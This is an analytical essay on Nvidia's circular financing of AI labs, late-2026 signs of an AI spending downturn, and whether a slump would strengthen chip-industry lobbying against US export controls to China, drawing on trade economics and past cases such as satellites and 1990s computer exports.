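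Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab, the lab uses the money to rent computing power, and the cloud company spends $6 billion of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia then reports $6 billion of sales funded with its own money. Critics call this circular financing. The chips are real and someone uses them, but the order might not have existed without Nvidia's money, so it is weak evidence of independent demand. Nvidia expects about a quarter of next year's business to come from labs it supports in such ways.

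Bond investors took the criticism seriously, though Huang called it "ridiculous". In July 2026, after Nvidia had announced $750 billion of AI deals, the annual cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record 0.82% of the amount insured (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*). That price was still low, implying a default risk of about 1.4% a year if creditors would recover 40% of their money in a default, a common assumption.

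On the August earnings call recorded by FactSet, Kress acknowledged that some people would call the arrangements circular. She replied that the labs have fast-growing numbers of paying customers and that Nvidia's risk is limited because other customers could use the same chips. She also said the nearly $50 billion invested in the labs was a small fraction of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period, which she did not define. The fraction was not small in the first half of FY27, when Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares, not all of them in AI labs, and generated $69.9 billion of free cash flow.

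The argument about reusing the chips holds during a shortage, when Nvidia could move a failed customer's chips to another customer in the queue. But a downturn severe enough to bankrupt a leading lab would probably shorten the queue too. Moving the chips also wouldn't cancel the Ohio guarantee, which covers the site, so Nvidia would need another tenant willing to pay similar rent.

Kress also said that independent lenders assess each neocloud project, and that six investment firms had agreed to help raise more than $500 billion for AI labs' data centres. By November the plan had raised nothing, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*. The agreement was a few pages long and did not commit the firms to provide any money.

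The main dispute was over who would bear the losses. Huang had said that Nvidia would cover at most 25% of a project's cost, and lenders wanted more. Nvidia's competitor Broadcom, which helps companies design their own AI chips, had guaranteed about 85% of a $35 billion deal for Anthropic. Lenders who ask for that much protection are not yet confident that AI labs can repay them, which supports the critics. By refusing to cover more, Nvidia limits its losses in a downturn, though it may also lose sales before one.

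### Signs of a downturn in late 2026

The Bank of England warned on 26 November that financing for AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making it more likely that trouble in one area would spread to others. Large cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Effects on other markets had so far been limited, and the Bank did not predict a downturn.

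Credit is already tighter for weaker borrowers. Some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have become choosier about data-centre deals, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. Kress said in December that neoclouds were recalculating how much they could afford to build because their financing costs had risen, according to udn's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡*. Marc Rowan, who runs the investment firm Apollo, said many neoclouds would lose access to capital if Nvidia stopped guaranteeing their projects.

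OpenAI's revenue is a more direct warning. It stalled after September and ended November at an annual rate of $50 billion, about 20% below the company's target for the quarter, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. OpenAI was also trying to raise $20 billion, after first seeking at least $30 billion at a higher valuation. On the earlier estimate, its existing and planned commitments for Nvidia systems total $300 billion to $480 billion, six to nearly ten times its annualized revenue. The company responded that its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter and its advertising was growing fast. Part of the problem was a slow start for its newest model, so OpenAI may have lost some customers to competitors. That would hurt Nvidia less than weaker demand for AI overall.

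Nvidia's shares fell by 7.8% to $138.81 on 4 December, the day after that report, about a third below the average of roughly $209 that Nvidia paid to buy back shares in the July quarter. The fall can't be attributed to doubts about AI alone, because the company was also investigating Huang's conduct and possible export violations. RTTNews' *NVIDIA Delays Quarterly Filing Following Internal Review* (2026) reported that Nvidia had found serious weaknesses in its internal controls and would file its quarterly accounts late.

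The main evidence against a downturn is orders, especially the cloud companies' $2.5 trillion backlog. Kress said in December that she saw no data pointing to a peak in capital spending and that customers had not changed their plans, according to MarketBeat.

Kress has good information about orders, but the absence of data showing a peak is weak evidence that none is coming. The largest cloud companies have not yet published spending figures for 2027 or 2028. She also spoke two days before the news about OpenAI, whose contracts make up part of the large cloud backlog. Lenders usually become cautious before customers cancel orders, so a full order book gives little protection against a credit problem that has just begun.

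One detail in Nvidia's accounts fits the more cautious view. Customers owed the company $81 billion in October, up 28% from $63 billion in July, while its quarterly revenue rose by 20%. Longer payment terms for financially strong customers explained an earlier increase and may explain this one.

### A downturn scenario for FY28

The scenario below asks how far demand outside China would have to fall before the closed Chinese market cost Nvidia sales. It uses these assumptions:

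- Customers outside China would buy $848 billion of Nvidia products in FY28 if their forecasts held.
- Nvidia can supply $742 billion, and its prices do not change.
- Chinese customers would buy $50 billion, Huang's estimate, if Washington and Beijing allowed it.
- Nvidia could use any spare capacity to fill Chinese orders.

| Demand compared with forecasts | Revenue without China | Spare capacity | Sales lost by staying out of China | Lost sales as a share of revenue |
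| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As forecast | $742bn | none | none | 0% |
| 10% lower | $742bn | none | none | 0% |
| 15% lower | $721bn | $21bn | $21bn | 3% |
| 20% lower | $678bn | $64bn | $50bn | 7% |
| 30% lower | $594bn | $148bn | $50bn | 8% |

Nvidia's loss from export denial grows quickly once demand is more than 12.5% below forecasts, and it reaches the full $50 billion at a shortfall of about 18%. Larger shortfalls create more spare capacity but don't increase the loss, because Chinese customers would not buy more. Chinese orders could fill about four-fifths of the spare capacity at a 20% shortfall, but only a third of it at 30%. Access to China would therefore help Nvidia most in a moderate downturn.

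Nvidia's revenue would not collapse in any of these cases. Even if demand were 30% below customers' forecasts, revenue would be 40% higher than in FY27. It would stop growing only if demand were half of what customers forecast or less.

Starting demand is probably the least certain number, since customers may ask for more chips than they need during a shortage. If true demand matches the lower estimate of $800 billion, suppliers start losing sales when demand falls about 7% below forecasts, instead of 12.5%. If demand fell 20%, China would be worth about 8% of revenue, almost the same as with the higher starting figure. The starting figure therefore affects when the closed market begins to reduce sales much more than how large the loss could be.

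The AI labs alone could push Nvidia past that point. The labs Nvidia supports financially should account for about $185 billion of its FY28 sales. If they cancelled more than 57% of those orders, the $106 billion queue would be too small to replace them. With the $58 billion queue, the threshold would be 31%.

Purchase commitments make each Chinese sale more valuable in a downturn. In the earlier example of a $100 chip, blocking a Chinese sale costs Nvidia $50 of profit when it has spare capacity. If Nvidia must pay for the parts anyway and has no other use for them, the cost rises to $75, the full price less the $25 tariff.

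Nvidia could absorb the cost of surplus parts. If demand were 20% below forecasts, they would cost about $17 billion, nearly four times the H20 charge but less than 4% of the roughly $490 billion of gross profit it would still earn. It could also use some of the parts the following year. Nvidia earned $65 billion in net profit in the October quarter, so a downturn of this size would damage its growth and share price long before it threatened its survival.

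The assumption about spare capacity makes the case for China look stronger than it is. Most of the surplus would be parts for Rubin, and Washington has licensed only older chips, which use different memory. Unless the US government allowed sales of newer chips, Nvidia could have a large surplus of Rubin parts and be unable to use them for Chinese orders. Chinese demand might also shrink. If AI disappointed its users everywhere, Alibaba and Tencent would presumably cut spending too, but a credit problem among American neoclouds might not affect the Chinese companies' budgets.

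### Memory makers and toolmakers

In a downturn, Nvidia's purchase commitments would shift some of its suppliers' losses to Nvidia. Memory makers would benefit most, because memory contracts account for most of the recent increase in these commitments. But higher prices produced much of Micron's record revenue, and weaker AI spending could lower the price of all the memory it sells outside such contracts. Investors still saw memory makers as at risk, and shares in Samsung and SK Hynix fell by more than 6% after the news about OpenAI.

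Toolmakers' sales could fall sharply if chip sales merely stopped growing, even if that barely hurt Nvidia. Suppose chip factories can make 100 chips a year and want to make 170 the next year, so they buy machines for 70 more. If they expect to sell 170 again in the third year, they need no extra machines, and toolmakers can sell them only spare parts, servicing and replacements. Upgrades to newer production methods would soften the fall, and Applied Materials may have some warning because its customers give it forecasts two years ahead.

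Their Chinese business would then matter more even if it didn't grow. If Applied's sales outside China fell by 20% from their October 2026 level and its Chinese sales held steady, China's share of its revenue would rise from 25% to about 30%. Unlike Nvidia, Applied still has its Chinese sales, so new controls on tools during a downturn would take away revenue it was relying on.

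## Whether a downturn would bring stronger lobbying, and whether it would work

Chip suppliers would gain more from permission to sell to China in a slump than in a shortage, but they might not lobby harder, and Washington might still refuse. Economists have studied for decades why companies lobby, mostly in disputes over imports. The evidence on how the US government treats exporters is thinner and comes from a handful of episodes.

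### Why shrinking industries get more help

Governments give a surprisingly large share of import protection to declining industries. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2002), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, list farming, textiles, clothing, footwear, steel and shipbuilding as the most protected sectors in the United States and Europe. They note that even when the US government helped its growing chip industry, it concentrated on products such as memory chips, where American companies were losing ground.

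The standard model of lobbying points the other way. In the model of Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, industries offer campaign contributions in return for tariffs, and politicians weigh the money against the welfare of voters. The tariff rate t that an industry ends up with is given by:

t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] × (z / e)

I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 otherwise. α is the share of voters represented by a lobby, and a is the weight politicians put on voters' welfare relative to contributions. z is the industry's output divided by imports of the same product, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises.

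Suppose the part in square brackets is 0.1 and e is 2. If the industry produces four times as much as the country imports, the tariff is 25%. If its output halves while imports stay the same, the tariff drops to 11%. A tariff raises the price of everything the industry makes, so an industry that makes less has less to gain. An empirical test of the model, in a paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, found that the pattern of US protection in 1983 fitted the model's basic predictions.

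Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud explain why declining industries get help by looking at who keeps the gains from lobbying. In a simple example, a factory must earn $10 a year to repay the cost of building it. In a boom it earns $10 and a tariff lifts that to $15, but newcomers then build factories until profits fall back to $10, so the original owner gets no lasting gain from lobbying. In a slump the factory earns $4 and the tariff lifts that to $9. Nobody builds a new factory to earn $9, so the owner keeps the whole gain and has more reason to lobby.

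In *Trade Policy and Loss Aversion*, the economists Caroline Freund and Çağlar Özden looked instead at how the public judges losses. They questioned 303 visitors to the Washington Mall in June 2004, putting one of three cases to each. In every case a product cost $40 with the tariff and $30 without it. When the tariff would save an industry from a $20 million loss and a 10% pay cut, 60% supported it. Only 37% supported a tariff that would raise profits and pay by the same amounts. When removing an existing tariff would cause the same loss and pay cut, 61% wanted to keep it.

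People in the survey cared more about losses than about equal gains, and measured both from their starting point. When Freund and Özden built this attitude into a lobbying model, protection rose as an industry declined, then fell as the industry became too small to matter. *The Effects of Loss Aversion on Trade Policy* adds that an industry is more likely to organise a lobby if it is making losses.

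### Whether trade barriers rise in recessions

Theories about why companies lobby do not show how often governments give in. Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Import protection, business cycles, and exchange rates*, counted the new temporary barriers that the United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada and South Korea imposed from 1988 to 2010, such as extra duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices.

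Until autumn 2008, import barriers followed the business cycle. A one-standard-deviation increase in the change in unemployment, roughly a typical swing, was associated with a 52% increase in products under new investigation in the following quarter. Bown and Crowley applied this relationship to the recession that followed the financial crisis, which implied new barriers on up to 15% of American imports other than oil, compared with the 2% to 3% that existing barriers covered.

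That surge did not happen. Weaker currencies in the United States and Europe explain part of the shortfall. Governments also stopped imposing new barriers on trading partners with weak economies, something they had readily done before. The study measured policy, not lobbying, so companies may have lobbied as hard as ever and won less protection.

Bown and Crowley quote an objection to the popular idea that tariffs rise in recessions because struggling companies lobby harder for them. The objection is that industries that buy the imports are struggling too, and have as much reason to lobby for lower tariffs. An account of lobbying in a downturn therefore has to explain why one side's pressure grows more than the other's.

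### What carries over to export controls

Export denial removes one group of customers and leaves the price of a company's other sales roughly unchanged. Grossman and Helpman's link between an industry's output and its tariff therefore does not apply directly, but their underlying idea that lobbying depends on what is at stake does. Jensen Huang estimated Nvidia's potential sales in China at $50 billion a year. Based on the earlier example of a $100 chip, those sales would lower Nvidia's gross profit by about $12.5 billion in a shortage, because they would displace more profitable ones, but raise it by $25 billion to $37.5 billion in a slump.

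One of the models Bown and Crowley used is closer to Nvidia's situation. In it, a manufacturer with limited capacity exports more when demand at home falls, and the importing country responds by putting up barriers. For AI chips, the exporter's own government has put up the barrier, so Nvidia would face it just when a slump made the company want to sell more abroad.

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's argument about newcomers fits Nvidia less well because rivals cannot quickly copy its chips and software. It could therefore keep much of the gain from selling to China even in a boom. It also does not need other companies to share the cost of lobbying. The economist Matilde Bombardini found that sectors whose companies differ more in size receive more protection, and traced this to the behaviour of individual companies. Both points help explain why Nvidia lobbied hard while it had more orders than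 chips. They also suggest that a slump would increase Nvidia's lobbying less than it would increase lobbying by a fragmented industry.

The survey on losses supports the toolmakers' case better than Nvidia's. Applied Materials still sells billions of dollars of machines in China, so it could describe a new control as a loss. Nvidia's forecasts already leave out data-centre sales there, and many people would see a reopening as a gain for a rich company. That difference might become less clear in a slump, once Nvidia began to report losses or lay people off. But the Mall visitors surveyed were judging an ordinary manufactured product, and they might have judged a chip with military uses differently.

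The objection about rival industries is weaker for chips than for most imports, because in a slump American cloud companies would care less about getting priority over Chinese buyers. AI labs are a partial exception. A lab that competes with Chinese models for paying customers would still want its rivals to be short of computing power, and might want this more if its own revenue had stalled.

American import law also helps struggling industries in a way that export law does not. Companies seeking protection from imports generally have to show that the imports have injured them, so falling profits strengthen their case. The Export Control Reform Act directs officials to consider how controls affect the economy, but an exporter whose sales collapse cannot file a similar claim for relief.

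### The chip slump of 2022–23

Washington already controlled AI chip exports when the last general slump in the chip industry reached its worst point. Demand for phones and computers had fallen after the pandemic, and customers were running down their inventories. World chip sales in the first quarter of 2023 were about 21% lower than a year earlier, and sales for the whole year fell by about 8%.

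The Biden administration introduced its October 2022 controls as chip sales were starting to fall. Lobbying became most visible in July 2023, when the chief executives of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia met senior officials in Washington, including the secretaries of state and commerce. The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly asked the administration to hold off on further restrictions until it had consulted the industry and outside experts more widely. On 17 October 2023 BIS extended the controls to more chips and more buyers.

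Sales fell and the industry lobbied, but policy still tightened. The industry may have won a concession on the details, since BIS created a lighter procedure for some gaming chips, but it failed to stop the rule. By July 2023, sales were already rising from quarter to quarter, though they were still below the previous year's level. Nvidia had recovered further, with revenue in the quarter to July twice that of a year before.

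Companies were lobbying that summer against an expected rule as well as in response to the slump. Nvidia's lobbying spending in 2025 and 2026 also rose when Congress was considering new restrictions, so it is hard to separate the effect of weak sales from that of pending legislation.

### Satellites after 1999

The satellite industry shows what can happen when Congress writes a control into law. In the 1990s American manufacturers often launched communications satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After several launches failed, two American companies, Loral and Hughes, advised Chinese engineers on the causes. Members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles.

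Congress used the annual defence bill in October 1998 to put communications satellites back on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods. From March 1999, when the change took effect, exporters needed State Department licences even for many sales to allies, and these were slower and harder to get than Commerce Department licences.

Sales collapsed soon afterwards, largely because the telecoms boom ended. The satellite phone company Globalstar filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and Loral, one of its owners, followed in 2003. American manufacturers also lost a large part of the world market to Europeans. The company now called Thales Alenia Space offered satellites with no American parts, so Chinese rockets could launch them. Estimates of the lost share vary widely, and the crash makes it hard to tell how much of the damage the controls caused.

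The industry lobbied for looser rules through much of the 2000s, but Congress gave it no general relief while sales were at their worst. Congress changed course after the Defense and State Departments, which it had asked to review the risks, reported in 2012 that the government could move most communications satellites off the Munitions List without harming national security. A law signed in January 2013 gave the president back the power to do so, and the new rules followed in 2014, long after the satellite market had recovered from the crash. Congress kept the ban on sending satellites to China, even for launch.

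The exporters therefore waited about 15 years for relief, which came roughly a decade after the bottom of their slump. Their lobbying may have brought about the review, but the relief depended on the Pentagon's judgment of the risk. The relief reopened other countries' markets, but China, the market that matters in the dispute over AI chips, stayed closed.

### Computer exports in the 1990s

The United States repeatedly loosened its controls on powerful computers during a boom. It set the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), an earlier measure similar to today's total processing performance. The table gives the speed above which an American company needed an individual licence to sell a computer to a civilian buyer in a group of countries that included China and Russia.

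| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Computer sales grew quickly for most of this period, and manufacturers lobbied throughout. Their best argument was a technical one, that ordinary processors were improving so fast that a business server would soon exceed a limit meant for supercomputers, and that a buyer could link several small machines together. Officials largely accepted that a control on goods anyone can buy does little for security.

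Congress slowed the process once. After Silicon Graphics computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, the 1997 defence bill required exporters to notify the government before many sales and the president to wait 180 days before raising the notification limit. The scandal led Congress to tighten policy while sales were strong. It later cut the wait to 60 days.

The January 2002 increase more than doubled the limit after a year in which world chip sales had fallen by about a third. But the increase that the outgoing Clinton administration announced a year earlier, at the end of the boom, had tripled it, so the limits provide no evidence that the slump helped the lobbyists.

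In these three cases, which are too few to establish a general rule, Washington loosened controls when officials thought the technology had become less sensitive or too widely available to control. Weak sales did not bring relief in 2023 or the early 2000s. Washington could loosen controls on AI chips, as it did on computers, if Huawei made comparable chips in large numbers, because denial would then withhold little from Chinese buyers. Chinese production would prompt that change, whether American sales were booming or falling.

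### Arguments a slump would strengthen

Falling demand would remove the argument that sales to China leave American buyers short of chips. In a slump, the exporter could easily meet the January 2026 rule's conditions on American orders and factory capacity. The cap on volume would tighten, however, because permitted sales to China would shrink as Americans bought fewer of the licensed chips. Companies would presumably ask BIS to change that condition first.

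Share prices would matter too, at least to President Trump. He intervened after Huang's resignation wiped about $1 trillion off Nvidia's value, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*. The American Conservative's *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* reported that Trump wrote during Huang's Senate hearing, "I don't want to be presiding over a Financial Collapse". That suggests he would take a plea from Nvidia seriously if its share price were falling.

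But in November he acted on that concern by helping to restore a chief executive. His administration kept the remote-access rule and blacklisted Megaspeed. A market fall can therefore bring help for a company without bringing it Chinese customers. A slump in AI spending would also be harder to reverse by selling to China. The $50 billion Huang hoped for is small beside the $1.3 trillion Nvidia expects the largest cloud companies to spend in 2027, and investors would be reacting mostly to the cloud companies' spending.

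Builders and electricians who lost work on cancelled data centres in Texas or Ohio would gain nothing from chip exports. Exports would do more for workers at Intel, Micron and the toolmakers, which run factories in the United States. These companies could make a convincing case to members of Congress about local jobs, especially if a new control threatened their remaining sales.

The 25% tariff on $50 billion of sales would also bring the government $12.5 billion a year, about 0.2% of federal revenue. Trump first asked for half of the revenue from H200 sales to China, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%, according to the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, which cited The Wall Street Journal. A higher rate gives the government more reason to allow sales but gives Nvidia less reason to want them. At 50%, the $100 chip in the earlier example would earn Nvidia $25 of gross profit instead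 of $50.

Huang made a broader version of this argument to the senators, telling them that more sales around the world would generate more tax revenue and pay for a stronger military. The argument might persuade some members in a budget squeeze, but most would compare that revenue with what the same chips could do for the Chinese military.

### Bills that would fix controls in law

A slump would put pressure on the Commerce Department first, because it can currently allow or block most chip exports without asking Congress. Several bills would change that. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argued that together they would write the controls into law, so that presidents could no longer bargain them away.

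| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and lets Congress block licences | Cleared for the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the same bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS license the renting of controlled chips over a network | Passed the House, not the Senate |
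| Four bills from Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner | Strengthen reporting, enforcement and staffing | Introduced in August, not passed |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would do most to limit the effect of lobbying in a slump. If the defence bill became law in December 2026, a downturn in 2027 would fall within the 18-month ban. After that, the bill would treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales, according to The Business Times. A company would then need the president's support and would have to avoid majority opposition in Congress.

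The Remote Access Security Act, by contrast, would give the executive branch more power without telling it how to use it. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that for nearly twenty years BIS has not treated cloud services as exports. The bill would change that by amending the Export Control Reform Act. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor the Senate version, which had not passed by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

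Even without the Remote Access Security Act, Congress may set some limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, since the OVERWATCH Act includes them, Eastland reported. The November 2026 rule already restricts the suppliers of those data centres, but an administration could withdraw it during a slump to revive orders from Southeast Asia. The Remote Access Security Act alone would not prevent that, because it would only permit BIS to act. Nvidia still told customers that the company and its customers could both face legal risks under the bill, and said in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

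The Husted–Warner bills would strengthen enforcement rather than limit sales. One would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring cases, and another would let BIS hire up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. Better enforcement would matter in a downturn, because a distributor with unsold chips has more reason to ignore where they are going.

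Trump could veto the defence bill, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects him to have to sign it because he wants higher defence spending and money for the war with Iran. West was quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, though he runs a group that campaigns for AI safety and has an interest in the outcome. Negotiators cleared the bills for the defence package on the day the article appeared, which should have raised the odds. Mint reported that the White House has signalled support for some of them.

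The House committee approved the OVERWATCH Act and the full House passed the remote-access bill by large majorities, but both votes came during the boom and do not prove that support would survive a slump. Members have not yet had to choose between the controls and layoffs in their own districts. Still, once a control is law, its opponents need a new majority to remove it, as the satellite makers found.

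### Security, diplomacy and Nvidia's standing

Officials justify the controls by what the chips can do for the Chinese military and Chinese AI developers, which does not depend on demand for Nvidia's chips. But scarcity does affect how much a sale to China narrows the American lead. During a shortage, a chip sold to China leaves the American side with one fewer and the Chinese side with one more, so the gap closes by two. In a slump, the American side loses nothing and the gap closes by one. An official who cares about the size of the lead could therefore find a sale to China about half as harmful in a slump, while one who wants China to have as few advanced chips as possible would see no difference.

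A severe slump could also make Nvidia's weakness a security problem. Representative Brian Mast, who is pressing for tighter controls, told reporters that Nvidia's destruction as a company would be one of the best things that could happen for China. If Nvidia had to cut research, the case for helping it would appeal to some of its critics. But Nvidia would probably stay very profitable even in a fairly deep downturn, so companies with weaker finances, such as Intel, could argue sooner that their weakness threatens security.

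Nvidia's own influence has depended more on access to Trump than on its sales. Before the H200 decision in December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believed that the president agreed with the stricter regime they were devising. Then Huang called him and recommended that the sales go ahead, and the policy changed, according to officials cited by Mint. This happened at the height of a boom, so a chief executive who can reach the president does not need a slump to win. A slump may not be enough to change policy without that access.

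That access is now less useful. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang told the committee he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". Nvidia has also signalled that it is open to limits on exports to American adversaries. To lobby a Democratic-controlled Congress for China sales in 2027, it would have to reverse a position it adopted under pressure a few months earlier.

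Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, saw merit in Huang's argument that Chinese companies should stay dependent on American chips. But BIS drafted the November rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the officials most open to Nvidia's case no longer decide alone.

Trade diplomacy could reopen the market without a slump. Trump wants to keep a truce with Xi Jinping, whom he is due to host at the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, and he has held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan to avoid a confrontation. He could offer chips as part of a wider bargain while the law still allows it. But Beijing would have to want them, and it kept out most of the H200s it could have had. Lobbying in Washington cannot remove that obstacle, even for a seller that has a licence and is desperate for sales.

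In a downturn, chip companies could also ask the administration for help that does not involve China, such as more licences for the Gulf, chip orders for government laboratories, or tax relief for data centres and factories. Each would face less resistance in Congress than a sale to Alibaba. Chip lobbying could therefore increase a great deal with little increase in lobbying over China.
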